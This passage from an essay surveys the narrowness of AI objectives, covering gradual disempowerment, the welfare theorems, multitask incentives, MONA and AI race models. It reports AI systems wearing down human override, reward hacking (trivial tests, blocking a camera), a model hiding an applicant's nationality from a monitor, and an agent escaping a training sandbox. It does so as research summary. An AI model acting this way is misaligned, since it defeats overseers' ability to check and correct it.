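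*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even a single AI system with a correctly specified welfare objective could rationally wear down people's ability to override it. Suppose people overrule a system ten times a year. They are wrong seven times, losing 1 unit of welfare each time, and right three times, gaining 2 units each time. On balance they lose 1 unit a year, so a system that counts only their welfare should take away their power to overrule it. But if the system has underestimated how bad its worst mistakes could be, people will no longer be able to stop them.

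But some options harm the people who have them, which is why some gamblers ask casinos to refuse them entry. Heitzig and Potham's system would weigh the power somebody gains from having a dangerous thing against the power she might lose by using it. It would therefore withhold the means of self-harm from a person who seemed likely to use them. However, measuring power doesn't account for suffering that leaves a person's options intact. If an app made somebody miserable every evening but left her as free as before, the system would not count her misery as a loss.

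People may also be unable to use the options they have. A library is no help to somebody who can't read, and this kind of problem is partly why Sen considers more than the goods people own. Heitzig and Potham's measure accounts for this because it counts only goals that a person would manage to reach. Teaching somebody to read therefore increases her power under this measure.

Heitzig and Potham's measure handles long menus less well. Suppose a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option. The measure rates a menu of 19 options highest, at 2.4 bits, although she would get the option she wanted only 53% of the time. A menu of four options gets 1.6 bits, although she would get the one she wanted 87% of the time. If the short menu already includes what she wants, she would be better off with it.

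A baby has very few options but can be comfortable or in pain. When ξ is 1, a baby with 0 bits keeps the aggregate at or below 0, however much anyone else gains. The system would therefore have a strong reason to give the baby choices it can't yet use, but no direct reason to relieve pain that doesn't affect what the baby can do.

People who are not yet born raise another problem, because the formula gives larger groups lower scores. Two people with 2 bits each have an aggregate of 1, and adding a third person with 2 bits would lower it to about 0.42. A system that could influence how many people were born would therefore have a reason to prefer fewer, even if everyone born would have a good life. Heitzig and Potham work with a fixed group and warn that such questions of population ethics will probably arise. If a system added up welfare instead, it could raise the total by adding people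 whose lives were barely worth living.

A designer can combine these measures. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could serve its user in the ordinary way, as long as it didn't reduce everyone's aggregate power in the long run. It could also gradually learn what people want and give those goals more weight. The first approach would stop an assistant from giving its user a slightly better day by leaving a bystander with no choices. It would still need some account of suffering, because the limit on lost power wouldn't rule out the app that makes people miserable.

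### Sensible choices that reduce everyone's influence

So far each system has had a designer who could correct its objective. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control over their future even if no AI system seeks power and each decision to use AI seems reasonable to whoever makes it.

The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they can't work without them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Workers can strike, customers can take their money elsewhere, and even a dictator needs some cooperation. If AI systems do most of the work, people will lose much of this leverage along with their wages.

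Competition could bring this about even if most people disliked the result. Suppose 100 firms can each gain 1 by letting AI systems make decisions that staff used to check. Each firm that does this also reduces people's influence over the economy, a loss worth 3 in total that is shared equally by the owners of all 100 firms. An owner who goes ahead gains 1 and loses only 0.03 from her own decision, so she does better by going ahead whatever the others do. But if all 100 go ahead, each owner gains 1 and loses 3. The fishing boat owners faced the same problem, though they were losing profit rather than influence.

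The pressure may start before AI agents can run firms on their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams outperform people working alone but reflect their members' values less well, more of the important work will match what people want less closely.

Losses in one area can also worsen losses in another. A company that profits from replacing people with AI can spend some of that money lobbying against laws that would protect workers. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. In culture, ideas that destroyed the communities holding them used to die out, but AI systems could keep spreading an idea however much it harmed people.

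Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. An AI system designed to protect welfare might accept relative disempowerment as long as people remained comfortable, while one designed to protect options could count their loss of influence as a harm from the start.

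Critics dispute how people would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, points out that people will still own capital after they stop earning wages. They can have AI systems invest it for them, and governments can tax whatever the AI systems earn. Because capital is unevenly shared, the author expects a small number of people to end up with power, and considers this about ten times more likely than everyone losing power while AI systems follow instructions. Those few people would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing power, and could agree among themselves to stop the process.

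This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but it offers little comfort to anyone outside the small group. People with no capital or useful labour would depend on the owners' goodwill or on a government that no longer needed their taxes. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a reply to common objections, argues that critics tend to defend one system by relying on another. For instance, they expect the state to control the economy, even though both are starting to need people less at the same time.

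Another question in the notes is whether handing decisions to AI systems would be bad if those systems were well aligned and more competent than people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly allows that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. Patients give up direct control in a similar way when they leave an operation to a surgeon, but they can refuse consent beforehand and change surgeons afterwards. Handing decisions to AI is much safer while people can still take them back, and Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that the loss of control would be effectively irreversible.

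A different criticism is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse, when strikes, new laws and changes in public opinion could slow or reverse a slide towards catastrophe. Jedlička also warns that the conflict over AI could itself be very disruptive. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but expect it to weaken as people lose economic and political power. If so, people would have to act while their work and votes still counted.

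Better objectives for individual AI systems would solve only part of this problem. In the example with 100 firms, an AI adviser that gave other people's losses a weight above about one third would recommend keeping the staff's checks, because 3 units of harm would then outweigh a gain of 1. But a firm that followed this advice would earn less than its rivals and might go out of business. Like the herders, the firms would need a rule that applied to all of them. Somebody would also have to estimate the harm, which the critics think could be much smaller than 3 units.

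## When is a narrow objective the better choice?

A firm that counts only its own gains may outlast one that also counts the harm it does to others. A much older argument for a narrow objective, from economics, is that under the right conditions people who look after their own interests also serve everyone else's.

### Self-interest in a market

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that we expect our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because they look after their own interests, not because they are kind. He thought a merchant who aims only at his own gain often does more for society than one who tries to help it.

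Prices can lead people who pursue only their own profit to act in ways that help others. If the wheat harvest fails, flour becomes more expensive. A baker who has heard nothing about the harvest uses less flour to protect her profit, which leaves more for others who will pay for it. To get the same result by weighing everyone's welfare, she would have to find out what flour is worth to every other possible user.

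Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu made the argument precise in 1951. They studied markets in which every buyer picks the goods she likes best among those she can afford, every firm makes as much profit as it can, and supply equals demand at the going prices. According to the first welfare theorem, the outcome is Pareto efficient, which means that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The theorem needs several conditions:

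- Everything people care about has an owner and a price, including clean air and goods that will arrive years from now.
- No buyer or seller is big enough to influence a price.
- Buyers know what they are getting.
- However much people have, they would always like a little more of something.

To prove this, suppose another arrangement would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new goods must cost more than she can afford at the going prices, or she would have bought them already. Everybody else's new goods must cost at least as much as their present ones, so the whole arrangement costs more than everyone's combined income. But all income comes from the resources people own and from firms' profits. Firms would therefore have to produce something more valuable from the same resources, which means at least one of them wasn't maximising its profit to begin with.

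The first condition excludes the courier's neighbours and the people who wanted the fish to survive from the theorem, because what they lose has no market price. People who aren't born yet can't bid for anything. The second condition matters because buyers who gained from the price war between two firms would lose those gains if one firm drove out the other. Even when every condition holds, an efficient outcome can be terrible, since it is efficient for one person to own everything if she would lose by sharing.

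A missing price isn't by itself a reason to change the courier's objective. If she tries to weigh her neighbours' losses, she has to guess how large they are and may guess in her own favour. With a toll, like Pigou's tax, she doesn't have to guess. A defender of narrow objectives can therefore argue that governments should correct prices and leave sellers to pursue profit.

However, a courier who cares only about money will also gain by lobbying against the toll or by crossing the meadow when nobody is counting. Her narrow objective is harmless only if somebody else knows the right toll and can make her pay it.

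### A goal that outsiders can check

A manager with several goals can justify almost any decision. Suppose closing an old plant would earn the owners 5 million, cost the workers 3 million, and give the town cleaner air. If her job is to balance all three interests, she can defend either closing the plant or keeping it open, and nobody outside the firm can show that she chose badly.

In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, first published in 2001, the economist Michael Jensen (2010) argues that maximising in more than one dimension is logically impossible, so purposeful behaviour needs a single-valued objective. For a firm, he proposes total market value as that objective. He also objects to performance systems with two dozen measures because they don't tell managers how much of one measure to give up for another.

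In another version of the article, Jensen proposes "enlightened value maximization", under which managers use the firm's long-run value to settle conflicts between employees, customers and others. A manager can therefore spend money on training or refunds if doing so makes the firm more valuable in the long run. Jensen says this serves society when there are no externalities and no monopoly.

His logical point supports having one objective, but not leaving things out of it. The total for everyone in the courier's table is a single number, and it ranks route B first. A manager could likewise cover all three groups with one objective by maximising the owners' gains minus the workers' losses plus the value of cleaner air.

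The argument about accountability is harder to rebut. A narrow measure that other people can check may restrain a manager more than a broad one she scores herself. Investors set a firm's market value, but a manager who adds up everyone's welfare may have to choose the weights. If she gives clean air enough weight, she can justify closing the plant no matter how much the workers lose.

But a measure that people can check also changes what employees do. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. The usual explanation was that when pay depends on results, a worker can lose money through bad luck and will want compensation for that risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this still left it unclear why fixed wages were so common.

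In their model, an employee divides her effort between tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Her wage is a fixed sum plus a bonus for each measured result. In the simplest case, she cares how hard she works in total but not which task she does, and she will do some work without a bonus because she prefers it to being idle.

Suppose a teacher will happily work 10 hours a week on a fixed salary. The school wants her to teach arithmetic and make pupils curious, but it can test only arithmetic. If she spends t₁ hours on arithmetic and t₂ on curiosity, the result is worth √(t₁ × t₂) to the school. She has no reason to prefer either task, so she divides her time equally, as the school asks, and the result is worth 5.

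If the school adds a bonus for test scores, an hour spent on arithmetic pays the teacher more than an hour spent on curiosity and is no more tiring. She may work 14 hours instead of 10, but she spends all 14 on arithmetic and none on curiosity, so the result is worth √(14 × 0) = 0. Even a tiny bonus would make her divide her time this way. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the tests measure arithmetic accurately and she works harder with a bonus.

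The result is less extreme if the teacher enjoys making pupils curious, because a small bonus won't draw all her effort away from doing so. The result also depends on the two tasks competing for her time. If better arithmetic lessons also made pupils more curious, the school could pay a bonus with less risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis also supports giving a narrow objective to someone whose job is narrow. Suppose the school has two such teachers. On fixed salaries, they spend a combined 10 hours on arithmetic and 10 on curiosity, and the result is worth 10. If one teaches only arithmetic, for a bonus, and works 14 hours, while the other spends 10 hours on curiosity for a fixed salary, the result is worth √140, or about 11.8. The arithmetic teacher can safely ignore curiosity because the other teacher is responsible for it, but the head teacher still has to care about both.

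The same problem can arise when a developer trains an AI agent by rewarding it for code that passes a set of tests. If making the code easy to maintain takes extra work and earns no reward, the agent will put less effort into maintainability as the reward for passing the tests increases.

### Why a bargainer might burn a bridge

Narrowing one's choices can be an advantage when another person knows about it, as the American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A bargainer who can't retreat may get better terms than one who can, because the other side knows that pushing her is pointless.

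Suppose an army holds an island with a bridge behind it. An attacker decides whether to invade. If he invades, the army can fight or retreat across the bridge.

| What happens | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker stays away | 10 | 0 |
| He attacks and she retreats | 4 | 6 |
| He attacks and she fights | 1 | −3 |

Once he has attacked, she gets 4 by retreating and only 1 by fighting, so she would retreat. He can work this out, so he attacks, and she gets 4. If she burns the bridge first, she will have to fight, and he would lose 3 by attacking. He therefore stays away and she gets 10, which is 6 more than if she had kept the option to retreat.

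The attacker has to know about the burned bridge and understand what it means before he decides. If there is a probability p that he attacks anyway, burning the bridge is worth 10(1 − p) + p, or 10 − 9p, which is more than 4 as long as p is less than two thirds. If he does attack, both do worse than if she had kept her retreat. The danger is greater if he has made a similar commitment, because then neither can back down.

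A narrow objective can deter an attack by ruling out retreat, as burning a bridge does. Suppose the defender's ruler appoints a commander who cares only about holding the island and would rather die than give it up. The attacker stays away even though the bridge is still standing, and the ruler gets 10. A commander who shared all of the ruler's concerns would retreat if attacked, so the ruler would get 4. Schelling noticed that bargainers use agents in this way, either by giving them instructions that are hard to change or by choosing agents whose motives differ from their own.

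This is a problem for objectives that protect future options. A system penalized for every state it can no longer reach would count burning the bridge as a loss, so it would leave the bridge standing. It could discover that it would gain by losing an option only if it had a model of how the attacker would respond.

Keeping options open also takes money and attention, even when nobody else is watching. Suppose a job-seeker can keep several offers open until she learns how good each one is. Each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and she loses 6 for each one she keeps open. With n offers, the best is worth 100n/(n + 1) on average.

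| Offers kept open | Average value of the best | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 6 | 44 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 12 | 54.7 |
| 3 | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| 4 | 80 | 24 | 56 |

She should keep three offers. The fourth gives her more choice, but it adds only 5 and costs 6. People sometimes give up too much to keep options open. In experiments that Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely published in 2004, players earned money by clicking inside virtual rooms. They gave up earnings to keep a room's door open when it would disappear unless they visited it from time to time.

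### Short-sighted AI with a far-sighted overseer

AI developers may have another reason to want a short horizon. A system that plans many steps ahead can get its reward in a way its developers neither wanted nor understand, which researchers call reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*), in which the AI system plans only for the short term and an overseer considers the long-term consequences.

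Ordinary reinforcement learning counts later rewards as well as the present one. Under MONA, the system chooses the action that maximises

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for that action and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, meaning how much the overseer expects the action to help later on. The system gains nothing now from setting up a reward for itself at a later step.

The courier earns 10 for a day on route A, 8 on route B and 9 on route C. Suppose a dispatcher subtracts 3 from A and C because they harm the neighbours, and another 2 from A because it wears out the meadow. The scores are then 5, 8 and 6, so even a courier who never thinks about tomorrow chooses B. The dispatcher has corrected both faults, but only because he thought about the meadow and cared about the neighbours.

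Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same right answer. If the task is to recognise prime numbers, for instance, and every test uses a prime, a program that always answers "yes" will pass. The MONA model got a lower reward in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

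In another setting, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that decisions based on nationality were always right and decisions based on cash flow were right 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, but its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only that detail. The MONA model's performance hardly changed, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

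The monitor made little difference. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid the information. The short horizon therefore accounted for most of the effect in this setting, which makes it a weak test of the benefit of good approval.

The third setting was a small board on which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera and push in two. Each box added 1 to the reward and each step subtracted 0.01. If pushing in one box takes 5 steps and blocking the camera to push in two takes 20, the rewards are 0.95 and 1.80, so an agent that plans far enough ahead will block the camera.

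*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the original researchers' results for neural networks on this board. With ordinary training, the agent used the trick 91.5% of the time and did the job properly 7.7%. With MONA and ideal approval, it never used the trick and did the job properly 99.9% of the time.

Real overseers are less reliable than that, so Heath replaced the ideal approval with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best of these runs, the agent also never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Longer training might have helped, but it might also have given the agents time to find a way to cheat.

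Approval can also bring the problem back if it depends on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on how the rest of the loan task turned out, using a fixed copy of the model to make the final decision, the agent again learned to pass on the nationality. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems sensible without waiting to see whether it works, and so lacks much of the information that would normally improve that judgement.

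This is also why MONA can make a system less capable. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved it, so a system trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss because a strategy that nobody understands may equally be bad. In January 2025, they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

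A short horizon doesn't prevent cheating in a single step either. The programming model could write code that listed the expected answers, and a chatbot can flatter its user in one reply. The agent still gains by persuading the overseer that its current action is good. If the overseer doesn't care about a bystander, the method doesn't protect her.

### When restraint lets a rival win

The arguments against pursuing a narrow objective don't help an agent that is about to lose to someone worse. If a careful developer slows down and a careless one builds a dangerous AI system first, slowing down may have made things worse, despite the careful developer's good intentions. People who reason this way think they have to win before they can pursue broader aims.

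Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined this reasoning with a model in their 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has some skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI system will be safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning.

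Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing just under s − 0.3, and would then get about s − 0.3. If the other team stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore stays behind as long as s is no more than 0.3/e, and the leader chooses the highest level of safety that keeps the other team behind.

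| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

The race is dangerous mainly because each team dislikes the other's success so much. With an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's safe AI system is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger. More information about everyone's skill can increase it too, because a team that knows it is only just ahead has a reason to take very little care.

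The model also shows that restraint isn't always self-defeating. Whether it helps depends on how the rival uses the extra time it gains. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader chooses full safety anyway. If the rival sees this, it can win with a safety level of almost 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to about 30%. If the rival doesn't notice and still chooses no safety, as in the original race, it wins and disaster is certain.

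A longer version of the argument is that good people should compete ruthlessly now and be good later. A related idea, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, is that an agent with good values can copy whatever a ruthless rival does to gain resources, then put them to better use. If that is right, pursuing a narrow objective temporarily sacrifices nothing in the long run.

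In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubted that agents with good values can always keep up with their competitors. He imagined "locusts" that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible, and would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Someone who wanted to use the galaxy for anything else couldn't copy them without destroying it. Refusing to lie, stopping to reflect, and having to protect fragile human bodies can also slow good agents down.

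Carlsmith distinguishes this from an ordinary arms race, in which both sides would rather spend less and so have a reason to agree on limits. The locusts don't have that reason because they like the race itself. Stopping them might require powerful controls on who can grow and how, which could lead to tyranny or stagnation. Carlsmith doesn't think the choice is easy, and he allows that a world of locusts might still contain some valuable things, such as intelligence and perhaps consciousness.

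AI companies in late 2026 looked more like the sides in an arms race, since several of their leaders said they would prefer to go more slowly. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

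On 30 November, Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic also moved over 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

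Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate how long delaying the training run would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median was only 2 to 3 days, though the group thought this slightly too low. Anthropic could still make progress during the delay because its other research was continuing.

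Amodei also proposed a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic will try 14 days, and he suggested the law start with 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group expected both to matter more than the training delay if companies kept to them throughout.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
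|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from one group's model, with a wide range of possible outcomes around them. They also measure only how much later the capabilities arrive. Six weeks of work on security could be worthwhile even if it gained no time, for instance by preventing a rival from stealing the model.

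Anthropic's delay shows that a company in a race sometimes has room for restraint, but not how much. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. No American company has a lead that long, so he thinks this probably requires an agreement with China. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small.

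Dario Amodei also thinks a successful company can make its rivals more careful. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but objects that Anthropic's speed also encourages rivals to go faster, and adds that a company could set the same example from second place. If so, concern for safety gives Anthropic less reason to stay in front than the argument from necessity suggests.

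OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It partly repeats the case for markets, crediting competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. But OpenAI also asks for limits on how capable AI systems may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

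OpenAI wants companies to share these rules so that careful ones don't fall behind. In September, after an agent broke out of a restricted training environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models, which it says came at "a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to one that didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (*People must remain in control of the future*, 2026).

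The race model shows how a shared safety rule could work and why somebody has to check that teams follow it. Suppose enmity is 1, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and both teams must take a safety level of at least 0.6. The leader can now choose 0.9 and still win, because its rival can't go below 0.6 to overtake it. The chance of disaster falls from 70% to 10%, and neither team has to care more about the other. But if nobody checks, the rival can win by secretly going just below 0.6, and the chance of disaster rises to about 40%. Ostrom's herders and fishers also needed somebody to watch the meadow or the nets, but a boat in the wrong place is much easier to spot than a competitor's carelessness in training its next model.
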